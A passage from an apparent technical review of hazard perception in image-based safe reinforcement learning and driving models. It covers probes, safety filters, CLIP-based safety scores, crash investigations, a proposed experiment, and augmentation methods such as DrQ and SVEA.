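The world model probably dropped the block because it was trained to predict the next latent and to infer the ball's pushes from the latents. A block that stays still for the whole episode may help little with either task. Safe SLAC is also trained to reconstruct the image. Keeping such a block helps with that at least somewhat, so the result may not carry over to similar agents. The study also covers only one maze and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two latents.

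The remedy for this fault is another encoder that uses the same image. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, but 11% of episodes ended in contact with the block and 37% in contact with a wall. With the filter on the safety latent, it reached the same share of goals, while block contacts fell to 1% and wall contacts to 6%. The filter on the planner latent also cut block contacts, to 3%, but it left the ball stranded in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal. Adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped, but the labels had a fixed weight of one, and a larger weight might have helped more.

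### Heat that a colour camera barely shows

No encoder can recover a hazard that the camera doesn't capture. Kim and colleagues studied this estimation gap with a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72°C. The colour camera shows some melting, but an infrared camera shows the temperature itself.

They trained a linear probe on encoded images to tell safe frames from unsafe ones, and measured how much of the uncertainty about the label each camera removed:

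$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{H(\hat{P},Q)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $X$ is the image, $Y$ is the safety label, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and $H(\hat{P},Q)$ is the probe's average prediction loss. If 10% of frames are unsafe, $H(Y)$ is about 0.47 bits, and a probe with a loss of 0.37 bits scores about 0.2.

Colour images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. The gap looks much smaller in plain accuracy, at 87% for colour and 97% for infrared, because most frames are safe and a probe that labels nearly every frame safe does well. Balanced accuracy, which gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight, was 63% for colour and 98% for infrared.

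On the real robot, a safety filter that used both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one that used only colour images failed to lift it in 17 of 20. Late detection can't explain all of these failures, because the colour-only filter often took over while the wax was still below the limit, and its learned fallback then left the pan on the hotplate. In one recorded lift, its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would also lead to overheating.

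Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy that needs the infrared camera only during training. They gave a new world model colour images as input but trained it to predict the infrared images as well. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, its probe score was 0.15, no better than before, and it took over earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with both cameras. The extra training taught the robot what to do about overheating, but it would still need the infrared camera while working to tell when the wax was getting too hot.

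In their rice-pouring task, the probe's target also mattered. A probe on colour images scored an almost perfect 0.96 at detecting whether rice had already spilled. Predicting a spill was harder because the bottle is opaque. A safety probe should therefore use labels for the near future as well as the present.

Kim and colleagues dealt with the unpredictable spills by making the filter more cautious. The camera-only version had to step in whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2%, while the version with an added touch sensor had to step in only at 24%. With these thresholds, both versions spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the touch-sensor version allowed the motion in 60% of trials and the camera-only version in 18%.

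### Hazards in the latent that the plan runs into

Cercola and colleagues found the opposite fault in Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA model that writes a short explanation of the scene before planning a trajectory. They built matched scenes in the CARLA simulator with and without a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead. A linear probe on the model's visual representation separated the two kinds of scene with an AUC of 0.998. Yet 58.1% of the planned trajectories entered the area of road covered by the obstacle.

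The model reacted to the obstacle, but not enough. At 8 metres, most plans braked almost to a stop but still reached the obstacle. The model still failed when it could replan as it approached. In 24 reconstructed real scenes, placing a stopped vehicle in the lane raised the front-collision rate from about one run in four to about four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid a collision.

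Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time to see what the plan depended on instead. Removing the record of the car's recent speed changed the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In 273 recorded real scenes, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the nearest obstacle in its path. The second correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those obstacles were cars parked at the kerb and didn't require braking. The matched simulated scenes are more convincing, because the plans in them went through the obstacle.

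Even the model's written explanation had little effect on its plan. When the researchers turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, the share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. A monitor that checked only the explanations would have wrongly predicted that the model's own vehicle was about to stop.

One more possibility remained, that the model couldn't plan a safe stop at all. Alpamayo-1.5 builds a trajectory by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps. The researchers left its weights unchanged and added a correction to each step:

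$$x_{\text{new}} = x + f(x, c) - \eta\,\nabla E(x, s)$$

In this simplified form, $x$ is the unfinished trajectory, $f$ is the model's own refinement, $c$ holds its usual inputs, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. The penalty $E$ grows as the trajectory runs past a safe stopping point calculated from $s$, the obstacle's position and size. When the simulator supplied exact geometry, the share of plans entering the footprint fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. The remaining cases were all at 8 metres, where there was too little room to stop. In a separate test where a car ahead stopped and only braking could avoid it, collisions fell from 13 of 24 runs to none.

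A real car doesn't get exact geometry from a simulator, so the researchers also tried to read the obstacle's position from the model's own visual representation. At six new sites, 65.0% of unguided plans entered the footprint. Guidance based on averages over the whole image reduced this to 28.6%, and a readout that preserved where things were in the image reduced it to 11.7%. The averages tended to place nearby obstacles too far away, which is the dangerous direction for an error. An AUC of 0.998 for detecting an obstacle's presence is therefore little evidence that a car could get an accurate enough distance from the same representation.

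If the hazard is in the latent, the obvious remedy is to strengthen its effect on the action, either while the model runs, as here, or by retraining. *Act on What You See* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retrained OmniVLA, a navigation model for robots that move among pedestrians. Linear probes detected approaching danger in the model with about 74% accuracy, but the model took no preventive action. The researchers labelled recorded frames by how close the robot came to an obstacle over the next second, then trained the model to slow down, steer away or stop in the dangerous ones. They also trained it to give people more room than objects. Out of 4,902 frames, the number with a near-collision fell from 2,460 to 334, and the robot still made 97% as much progress as the human demonstrators.

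Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to act on what it already represented, but that may be only part of the explanation. A probe accuracy of 74% leaves a lot of danger undetected, and the retraining changed shared parameters as well as the part that outputs actions, so the model may also have become better at detecting danger.

Similar gaps appear in other robots. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how robots pass different obstacles in the same position. The models could tell which obstacles called for more caution, but they didn't consistently pass a baby more slowly or at a greater distance than a bin. Models that control the robot by writing a program produced better motion when they first chose the clearance and speed in a separate step.

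*Beyond Behaviour* (2026) finds that the vision and language parts of several VLA models respond as an accident approaches, while the parts that generate actions respond less. However, much of this response may reflect movement in the scene rather than danger, because accounting for object motion and changes in appearance removed about two-thirds of it. Models can also fail to act reliably on information unrelated to hazards. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), probes identified the object a robot had been told to pick with essentially perfect accuracy, yet the robot did not reliably choose it.

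### A safety score that tracks the scene

Some researchers use a score from CLIP, a model already trained to match images with captions, so that the agent doesn't have to learn to detect danger itself. The score depends on whether the camera image is closer to captions such as "the racecar is following the track perfectly" or to captions about crashing. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, added such a score to a Lagrangian agent's reward in the driving simulator MetaDrive. They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the budget.

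| MetaDrive setting | Catastrophe rate without CLIP | Catastrophe rate with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The improvement on Hard with CLIP may not mean that CLIP warns of collisions. With CLIP, 28.6% of Hard episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it, so some of the improvement may come from cars that drove less. The design also fed the average danger score into the update of $\lambda$, but this can't explain the improvement, because replaying the logged updates without that term changed $\lambda$ by less than 0.0004. On the FormulaOne racetrack, none of the CLIP scores rose before a collision, including the similarity to captions about danger.

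In a follow-up, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, audited the score itself. It starts with the margin $m$, the average similarity to four safe captions minus the average similarity to four danger captions. The confidence is then

$$\kappa = \big|\,2\sigma(100\,m) - 1\,\big|$$

which is near zero when both groups match the image equally well and near one when one group matches clearly better. They computed it on trajectories from policies that never received it, so it couldn't influence the driving. Over 180 FormulaOne episodes with 130 separate contacts, the confidence dropped about 20 steps before contact, even compared with moments when hazards were at a similar distance and angle. The drop therefore contained some warning of contact.

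But the score dropped by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and by 0.34, which is not distinguishable from zero, when it was near. A hazard detector should respond most strongly when a hazard is close. The researchers didn't formally test the difference between the two drops, but changing the captions also suggests that the score wasn't detecting hazards. Negating the safe captions left the drop almost unchanged, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed it. A score based only on what all eight captions have in common, a car on a racetrack, kept 73% of the effect. The score probably drops because a car about to crash is often already pointing away from the track, so the picture looks less like the scene in the captions.

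The result also depended on the camera. When the same moments were rendered from four viewpoints, only the view from the car showed a clear drop before contact in FormulaOne, while only the overhead views did in one Safety-Gymnasium navigation task. Moving the camera can therefore remove the warning even when the hazards and the driving stay the same.

Finally, they trained new agents on MetaDrive's Hard setting and varied how the confidence scaled the reward bonus. The catastrophe rate was 28.1% without CLIP, 19.2% with the real confidence, 17.6% with the confidence fixed at a constant, and 21.0% with values replayed from a different episode. The comparison is too small to show that the real and constant versions are equally good, but the improvement doesn't require the confidence to follow the current image. The bonus in the earlier MetaDrive experiment also included the similarity to safe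 captions. If this one did too, the bonus still depended partly on the image even when the confidence was constant.

A score like this measures the wrong thing, so neither a new encoder for the policy nor a stronger link to its actions would fix it. The score needs to be checked against real hazard positions before anyone trains with it, and any improvement it brings needs to be compared with that from a constant score. Using a larger CLIP model, or two short captions with more distinct meanings, made the danger score rise before contact. Tetteh and Fleming say it is still untested whether the rise with the larger model reflects the hazard. A score that depends on resemblance to a familiar scene could also change when someone replaces the road surface or dims the lights, even if every hazard stays in place.

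### What happens to these tests when the image changes

Most of these experiments used unaltered images, and none tested the internals of an agent trained under a CMDP to act on images. The maze planner and the wax-melting robot had safety filters but no cost budget. Alpamayo-1.5 and OmniVLA weren't trained under a cost budget either, and the constrained agents in the first CLIP study acted on vectors of measurements. The experiments show that each fault exists, but they can't show which one caused SafeVLA's rise in cost.

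A few studies of driving and navigation did alter the images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) corrupted the camera input of a driving planner called VAD and then blanked it completely. Object detection collapsed, but the planned trajectories barely changed. Changing the speed input changed the trajectories greatly. About 74% of the driving data was going straight, so a planner could do well by continuing at its current speed. An agent whose behaviour stays the same under blur or glare may therefore not be using the camera to avoid hazards, and only a test that changes the hazard can rule this out.

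Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, took 246 real street scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two edited versions of each, one with the pedestrian erased and one darkened to look like night. An independent detector still found the pedestrian in about 90% of the darkened images, so the hazard usually remained visible. For all six driving policies they tested, darkening the scene moved the planned trajectory further on average than erasing the pedestrian did.

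Yang and colleagues then looked at 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian in view would have brought the car within a metre of the pedestrian. Showing the pedestrian to the policy led to real avoidance in only 15 cases (1.9%). The recorded car was standing still in most scenes, so they told the policies it was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second, which may have conflicted with the images. The policies also couldn't replan as the car moved. The policies' internal representations weren't probed, so the failure to react could come from either the encoder or the policy.

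Wang and colleagues kept a pedestrian in the same place and varied only the person's contrast with the background. The robot made a wider detour when the contrast was higher. Fog or weak light could therefore make the robot pass closer to people well before it hides them from view.

Probes also need to be retrained for altered images. The hazard probe that Cercola and colleagues trained on CARLA images stopped working on images from a different renderer. After they retrained it on the new images, it could detect obstacles again but still had trouble telling a stopped car from a moving one. The information was still present after the change in appearance, but the old probe could no longer extract it. A policy with frozen weights could fail in the same way.

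For the floor robot on a new carpet, a researcher would therefore need to test the old probe, a retrained probe, and the policy on matched scenes with and without a patch. If only the retrained probe works, the encoder still encodes the patch, but in a form the policy may not be able to use. Retraining the policy on the new latents could then be enough, without replacing the encoder.

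## Is hazard perception lost sooner than goal perception?

When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours in their TurtleBot task, SafeVLA's average cost rose by 55%, from 14.6 to 22.6, while its success rate fell by 15%, from 0.34 to 0.29. It is tempting to conclude that the robot stopped recognising hazards sooner than it stopped recognising its goal. But that runs together three different claims:

- Decoding: as images get worse, the latent loses information about hazards sooner than it loses information about goals.
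- Response: the policy's reaction to hazards weakens sooner than its reaction to goals, whatever the latent contains.
- Outcome: cost rises by a larger percentage than reward falls.

Reward and cost figures test only the outcome claim, which can be true even if the robot perceives hazards and goals equally well. Suppose blur raises the floor robot's miss rate from 5% to 10% for both hazards and goals. Cost doubles from 20 to 40, as in the earlier example. Missing a goal has a much smaller effect because the robot can look again. If it needs 100 steps to reach a goal when it doesn't miss the goal, and each failed look adds 20, the average rises from about 101 steps to 102. The robot then reaches about 1% fewer goals, so reward falls by about 1%.

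### Putting the two losses on one scale

A fairer comparison asks how close each change comes to making the object invisible. To find out, a researcher erases the hazards from otherwise clean images but leaves them in the simulator, where they still incur cost. A second test does the same with the goal. Then

$$\text{hazard loss} = \frac{C_{\text{altered}} - C_{\text{clean}}}{C_{\text{hazards erased}} - C_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \text{goal loss} = \frac{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{altered}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{goal erased}}}$$

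where $C$ is average cost and $R$ is average reward. A loss of 0 means the altered image did no harm, and a loss of 1 means it did as much harm as erasing the object.

If the number of encounters and the cost per miss stay the same and the miss rate goes from $m$ to $m'$, hazard loss equals $(m'-m)/(1-m)$, the share of previously detected hazards that the agent now misses. Any cost that the agent incurs on purpose cancels out if it also stays the same.

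Here is an example with invented numbers. Erasing the hazards makes the robot miss all 20 of them, at 20 units each.

| | Clean | Blurred | Object erased | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 20 | 40 | 400 | 0.05 |
| Reward | 30 | 27 | 6 | 0.13 |

The loss of goal perception is more than twice the loss of hazard perception. Cost and reward alone would suggest a problem with hazards, because cost has doubled while reward has fallen by only 10%.

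Tayal and Nambi didn't test SafeVLA with erased hazards, but their results include a rough substitute, the cost of a model that started from the same weights and trained without any safety mechanism. On the TurtleBot task, that model had a cost of 22.2 on clean images, so the new colours wiped out the whole benefit of SafeVLA's safety training. In household navigation, new colours raised SafeVLA's cost by 88%, which sounds worse, but the model without safety training had a cost of 13.2, and SafeVLA lost only 14% of its advantage. (A model without safety training may still avoid some obstacles, so erasing the hazards could raise cost further.)

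Episode totals mislead when the robot changes how much it moves. In the earlier dim-light example, the robot comes close to only four patches and fails to detect one of them. Its total cost is 20, the same as on clean images, so the hazard loss computed from totals is zero. Per encounter, the cost is 1 on clean images, 5 in dim light and 20 with the hazards erased, which gives a hazard loss of 0.21.

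A robot that stops moving in the dark has zero cost, so its hazard loss comes out slightly below zero, which misleadingly suggests that darkness made it safer. Its cost per encounter is undefined (zero divided by zero) because it encountered no hazards, so the test provides no evidence about hazard perception. The robot also earns no reward, so its goal loss is 1.25 even if its latent represents the goal perfectly. Researchers should therefore count encounters from positions in the simulator and report the count next to the losses.

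If erasing the hazards hardly changes the cost, the denominator of hazard loss is near zero and the measure is meaningless. Such a small change still suggests that the policy wasn't using the hazards' pixels in the first place. Even a well-measured hazard loss combines how well the policy decodes the hazards with how it responds to them, so separating the two also requires a probe.

### Labels and training views

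Hazard perception may be lost sooner because a safe agent rarely incurs cost during training. If each step in a hazard adds one unit of cost, an agent that meets a budget of 25 incurs cost on about 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode, or 0.2% with a budget of 2. Reward is often far more frequent. In the Fading tasks, Safety-Gymnasium gives the robot a small reward whenever it moves closer to the goal and a penalty whenever it moves away, so almost every step provides some information about where the goal is.

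Tayal and Nambi train their safety critic on stored experience because new runs of the current policy contain too few unsafe moments, and they list environments with very rare unsafe events as a remaining limitation. An encoder trained on few unsafe moments may learn a crude cue for them, such as a blue floor, that fails when the colour changes.

On the other hand, an agent may see hazards far more often than it incurs a cost from them. If ten hazards lie evenly around the floor robot and its camera covers 90 degrees, an average image contains 2.5 of them, whereas there is only one goal at a time. An encoder that learns to reconstruct images, like Safe SLAC's, trains on all of these views, with or without a cost. An encoder trained mainly on reward and cost learns much less from them. The rare-label argument is therefore stronger for agents with the latter kind of encoder, and label counts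 alone are not enough to judge it.

### Size depends on distance, and the distance that matters depends on speed

Flat hazards are hard to see from a low camera. Suppose the floor robot's camera is 20 cm above the floor and its 64 rows of pixels cover 60 degrees. A patch that is 40 cm deep, at distance $x$, covers a vertical angle of about

$$\frac{h\,\ell}{x\,(x+\ell)}$$

in radians, where $h$ is the camera's height and $\ell$ is the patch's depth. The angle shrinks roughly with the square of distance. For an upright goal post, it shrinks only in proportion to distance. With a post 30 cm tall, the heights in the image are:

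| Distance | Hazard patch | Goal post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 6 pixels | 26 pixels |
| 2 m | 1 pixel | 9 pixels |
| 2.4 m | 0.7 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 4 m | 0.3 pixels | 5 pixels |

At any given distance, it would take much less blur to hide the patch than the post. But the robot doesn't need to see both at the same distance. At 1 m/s it needs 0.7 m to stop, and at that distance the patch is 6 pixels high. A goal on the far side of the room, 4 m away, is 5 pixels high, so the same blur could hide the goal first. At 2 m/s, with the same reaction time, brakes, camera and encoder, the robot needs 2.4 m to stop. At that distance the patch covers less than one pixel, so blur would hide it before the goal.

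A fast-moving car has to detect hazards while they are still far away and look small in the image. *Descriptor* (2026), which describes a thermal-camera dataset for driving, cites US rules under which a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian from at least 50 m away to have time to brake. In two thermal datasets, more than 35% of the labelled people are at most 29 pixels tall. A navigation target such as a lane line, by contrast, starts right in front of the car.

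### Arguments that concern only the outcome

A robot that overlooks its goal can usually find it a few seconds later, but one that overlooks a hazard and enters it can't undo the mistake. This asymmetry makes cost more sensitive than reward to momentary errors, but it doesn't show what the latent contains. It also matters less when an error persists. If a new carpet makes the goal undetectable for the whole episode, the robot can't recover by looking again.

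Losing track of the goal can also hide a failure to perceive hazards. A robot that doesn't know where to go may stay put and come close to fewer hazards, as SafeVLA probably did with scrambled instructions. Or it might wander in search of the goal and come close to more hazards. Measuring cost per encounter removes both effects from the comparison.

### What object detectors miss

Object detectors give more direct evidence about perception because they output the objects they find and don't choose actions. Their accuracy generally falls as images get worse, as *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) shows for four detectors on everyday photographs. But comparing hazards with goals requires knowing which objects the detectors stop finding first.

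In *Evidence of Absence* (August 2026), Xu and Sankar studied how far a driver-assistance system should rely on a camera that shows an empty road. They added blur, darkness and noise to videos of road junctions and checked whether a detector still found the vehicles. On clean images, it missed 4% of vehicles straight ahead and 14% of those 20 to 30 degrees to the side. Under the harshest noise, it missed 97%. The miss rate rose steadily with severity for all three kinds of degradation, and a larger detector lowered it only slightly.

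The result for angles could matter for a robot that turns to face its goal, because the goal is then in the middle of the image, while a hazard the robot is about to clip may be near the edge. But Xu and Sankar tested detection only on vehicles, so there is no goal object to compare them with, and no agent acted on the detections.

Low light can impair detection even more. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors on drone photographs of people in open country. When they simulated a loss of 4.5 stops of exposure, which leaves about 1/22 of the light, none of the detectors found anyone in either of two datasets. They describe this light level as dim dusk, not darkness. On 300 real night images, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Simulated rain, by contrast, reduced detections by at most 11% on one of the datasets.

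When the detectors found someone in a corrupted image, the box usually stayed on the person, so the main error was missing people rather than misplacing them. The operator got no warning of a miss, because a frame with an undetected person looks the same to the operator as an empty one.

A pedestrian in front of a car is a hazard, while a lost hiker is a rescue drone's goal, and darkness can hide either. If a detector is trained on labels for both, there is no obvious reason why it would lose one sooner because of its role. Role might matter for an agent that learns from reward and cost, so detector results can't settle the argument about rare labels.

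Contrast alone doesn't predict what a detector will miss. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's heaviest smoke and heaviest dust left images with almost the same overall contrast, but one detector found 39% of people through the smoke and only 6% through the dust. The dust was brown and grainy while the smoke was grey, so colour or fine texture may explain the difference.

An object's size doesn't fully predict whether it stays detectable. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) shows examples in which night is the hardest condition, and in which large, distinctive vehicles stay detectable in fog while the number of detected objects falls. The results on *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving images with three densities of fog, differ. The figures below give the average precision of a detector trained and tested in fog. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that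 falls with both missed and false detections.

| Fog | Car | Truck | Large vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.849 | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| Moderate | 0.858 | 0.592 | 0.698 |
| Dense | 0.867 | 0.400 | 0.674 |

The score for cars was slightly higher in dense fog than in light fog, while the score for trucks dropped by almost a quarter. Trucks are bigger than cars, so size can't explain the difference. Trucks may have been rarer in training, which would fit the argument about rare labels, but they may also vary more in shape.

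Miss rates also vary within a single class. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27% of pedestrians who were largely hidden and 3% of those in full view. Distance may explain some of that difference, since the hidden pedestrians were about 17 m away on average and the visible ones 13 m. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) finds that several pedestrian detectors more often miss people who stand with their legs together or are seen from the side, as people waiting at a kerb often are. A comparison of "pedestrians" with "goals" would therefore depend on which pedestrians the researcher picked.

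Detectors lose some objects much sooner than others, and the differences are large enough to produce the pattern seen in SafeVLA. But these differences depend on lighting, viewing angle, the object's appearance and anything blocking it. An object that is small, dim or half hidden will probably be lost first, whether it is a hazard or a goal.

### Crashes in glare, fog and darkness

Some real crashes resemble the outcome claim, in that the car stayed on course and hit something in its path. The clearest record is of a crash in Philadelphia in March 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was traveling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone when it hit a stationary car at 3:16 a.m., killing two people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

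The lane markings were clearly visible, and the Ford stayed in its lane for the last five seconds. Its forward camera system detected no threat. A system that combines camera and radar registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, probably from the radar, and gave it a confidence of 0, when automatic braking requires 5. Yet a stored camera image from one second before the crash shows a vehicle about 100 feet ahead.

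Even so, the crash doesn't separate a failure of perception from other causes. Another car ahead of the Ford swerved out of the way and may have blocked the view until shortly before the crash. The NTSB notes that manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary object that only the radar detects, because radar often gives false detections. If that happened here, the failure was partly a deliberate choice to avoid braking for phantom hazards. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, due to alcohol and probable phone use. In a similar night crash in San Antonio, the NTSB found that the car's inability to detect and respond to a stopped vehicle had contributed, but the driver's distraction was again the probable cause.

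Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies only on cameras, so radar can't have affected its record. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA reported that the car killed a pedestrian in one of them. By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and that in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system gave no alert about the poor visibility or gave one only just before impact.

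NHTSA's summary doesn't report whether FSD was still following its route correctly, so it can't show that FSD could still perceive the route after it stopped perceiving the obstacle. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, requests the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also requests images of the path that the car was planning before each crash. Together, these could show whether the planned path was sensible apart from ignoring the vehicle that FSD hadn't detected.

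Crash records are also biased, because they would contain mostly missed obstacles even if fog hid routes and obstacles equally often. A car that misses an obstacle may hit it and end up in a federal database, whereas one that loses its route may just slow down, take a wrong turn or hand control back to the driver. Phantom hazards attract less concern for a similar reason. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated danger, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

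Neither FSD nor Ford's system is known to be a CMDP agent, and in both cases a human driver was supposed to be watching the road. The records show that missing an obstacle in conditions like these can be fatal, but not that an agent's latent representation loses hazards sooner than goals.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive test has to make hazards and goals equally easy to see, then degrade one at a time. The Distracting Safety Gymnasium of Lesy and colleagues already lets the user recolour chosen objects. A simulator also knows which pixels belong to which object, so a researcher could extend the same idea to blur, noise and contrast. The experiment would go as follows:

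1. Give hazards and goals the same shape and size, and colours that contrast equally with the floor. Train half of the agents with blue hazards and green goals, and the other half with the colours swapped. Each group needs several training runs.
2. Freeze the agents. Start each trial with the robot moving towards a hazard, with a goal beyond it and free space for a detour, so that every trial contains one encounter and one chance to reach a goal.
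3. Degrade only the hazard's pixels, only the goal's pixels, both or neither, at several levels of severity. Add trials with the hazard erased from the image and trials with the goal erased.
4. Record cost per encounter and reward per trial, and calculate the two losses.
5. Train new probes at each severity, with equal numbers of examples, to detect the hazard and the goal from the latent.

The colour swap matters because matching contrast isn't enough, as the smoke and dust results showed. If agents lose blue objects sooner in both groups, the cause is the colour, not the object's role. Severity also has to match the object's size in the image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani set their blur in proportion to the whole frame, so it was 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other, although most people in both were a similar size in pixels. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under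 Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detection, is a useful model for reporting the results. It sorts results by object size over ten levels of fog and also counts false detections.

Two control conditions would catch misleading results. Blurring only one object can leave a visible outline that an agent might react to, so the first control applies the same blur to an equally large patch of empty floor. The second includes some trials without a hazard, because a robot that stops whether or not a hazard is present has zero cost even though it isn't responding to the hazard.

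With those controls in place, the main outcomes would separate the three claims:

| Probe results as severity rises | Losses as severity rises | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard score falls sooner | Hazard loss rises sooner | The latent loses hazards sooner, and behaviour follows |
| Both scores fall together | Hazard loss rises sooner | The policy's response to hazards weakens sooner |
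| Both scores fall together | Both losses rise together | A larger percentage rise in cost reflects only how the task scores errors |
| Goal score falls sooner | Goal loss rises sooner | The latent loses goals sooner |

To distinguish a 5% miss rate from a 10% one, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher needs about 430 independent encounters per condition, which is manageable. Differences between training runs are likely to be a bigger problem, so testing ten agents for 100 trials each would be more informative than testing one agent for 1,000.

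Matching hazards and goals in everything but their role would show whether role matters by itself, but not why. Repeating the experiment with cost budgets of 25 and 2 would test the argument about rare labels, since the agent sees fewer examples of cost under the stricter budget. Training with one hazard and then with ten would test whether repeated views make up for the missing labels. Running the same trials at 1 m/s and 2 m/s, with flat patches and upright posts instead of matched shapes, would show whether the geometry of an ordinary task matters more than either label rarity or repeated views.

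## Training on altered images: what augmentation protects

Augmentation means training on altered copies of images so that the agent learns to ignore the alteration. If the floor robot trains on a thousand different floors, a new carpet should affect it less. Many studies show that augmentation can maintain reward on unfamiliar images, but nearly all of them use agents without a cost limit. That matters because an alteration can leave the reward estimate correct and still teach the agent the wrong cost.

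### Four ways to alter an image

In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) use random shift, which moves the image by up to four pixels in each direction. They pad each side of an 84-by-84 image with four copies of its edge pixels, then cut an 84-by-84 window from a random position.

Random convolution, a colour augmentation that takes little compute, passes the image through a small filter with random weights. This changes colours and textures but leaves most outlines in place.

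Image overlay blends the image $o$ with an unrelated photograph $\varepsilon$:

$$o' = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,\varepsilon$$

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced this with $\alpha = 0.5$ and photographs from a collection of 1.8 million scenes.

Domain randomisation changes the simulated scene instead of the finished image. For example, *Pre-training of Deep RL Agents for Improved Learning under Domain Randomization* (2021) puts random textures on every object and the background, and moves the camera slightly. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) tested each type of change separately on a small task, locating a cube in real images after training in simulation. Realistic textures worked much better than computer-generated patterns. Random lighting didn't help, and altering the finished images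 helped only slightly.

### DrQ: averaging over altered copies

Random shift became popular as a way to learn from fewer images, not to protect against unusual ones. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents with larger encoders did worse even on clean images, a sign of overfitting, and that random shifts greatly reduced the problem. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) later reported that the same base algorithm averaged 265 out of about 1,000 points on six clean tasks without shifts, and 808 with the full method.

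That method, data-regularized Q (DrQ), relies on one condition. For an alteration $f$ with random settings $\nu$, the correct value of every action must stay the same:

$$Q(o,a) = Q(f(o,\nu),a)$$

If this holds, an altered copy is as good a basis for a value estimate as the original, and averaging over several copies reduces random error. DrQ averages the critic's training target over $K$ altered copies of the next image $o'$:

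$$y = r + \frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(f(o',\nu_k),a'_k\big)$$

It then trains the critic towards $y$ on $M$ altered copies of the current image. If the reward is 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and two shifted copies give estimates of 9.6 and 10.4, the mean estimate is 10 and the target is $y = 1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$.

Kostrikov and colleagues warn that many alterations used in object recognition, such as flips and rotations, would break the condition. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but if the floor robot's goal is on the left, mirroring the image puts the goal on the right, and turning left no longer looks correct.

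### SODA and SVEA: stronger alterations, steadier training

Training on images shifted by four pixels does little to prepare the robot for a new carpet. Stronger alterations can help, but they often make training unstable. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, trace the instability to two causes. First, the training target is computed from the next image, so randomly altering that image makes the target vary. Second, when the critic fits the altered images poorly, its errors on them dominate training and worsen its estimates for clean images too.

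Hansen and Wang's soft data augmentation (SODA) trains the policy and critic only on clean images. After every second ordinary update, an extra step trains the encoder so that the latent of the clean image can be predicted from an altered copy.

Hansen, Su and Wang's own method, SVEA, shows the critic both versions but computes the target only from clean images. With equal weights, the critic minimises

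$$\big(Q(o,a)-y\big)^2 + \big(Q(f(o,\nu),a)-y\big)^2$$

where $y$ comes from the clean next image. The policy trains on clean images only and benefits from the altered ones through the encoder it shares with the critic.

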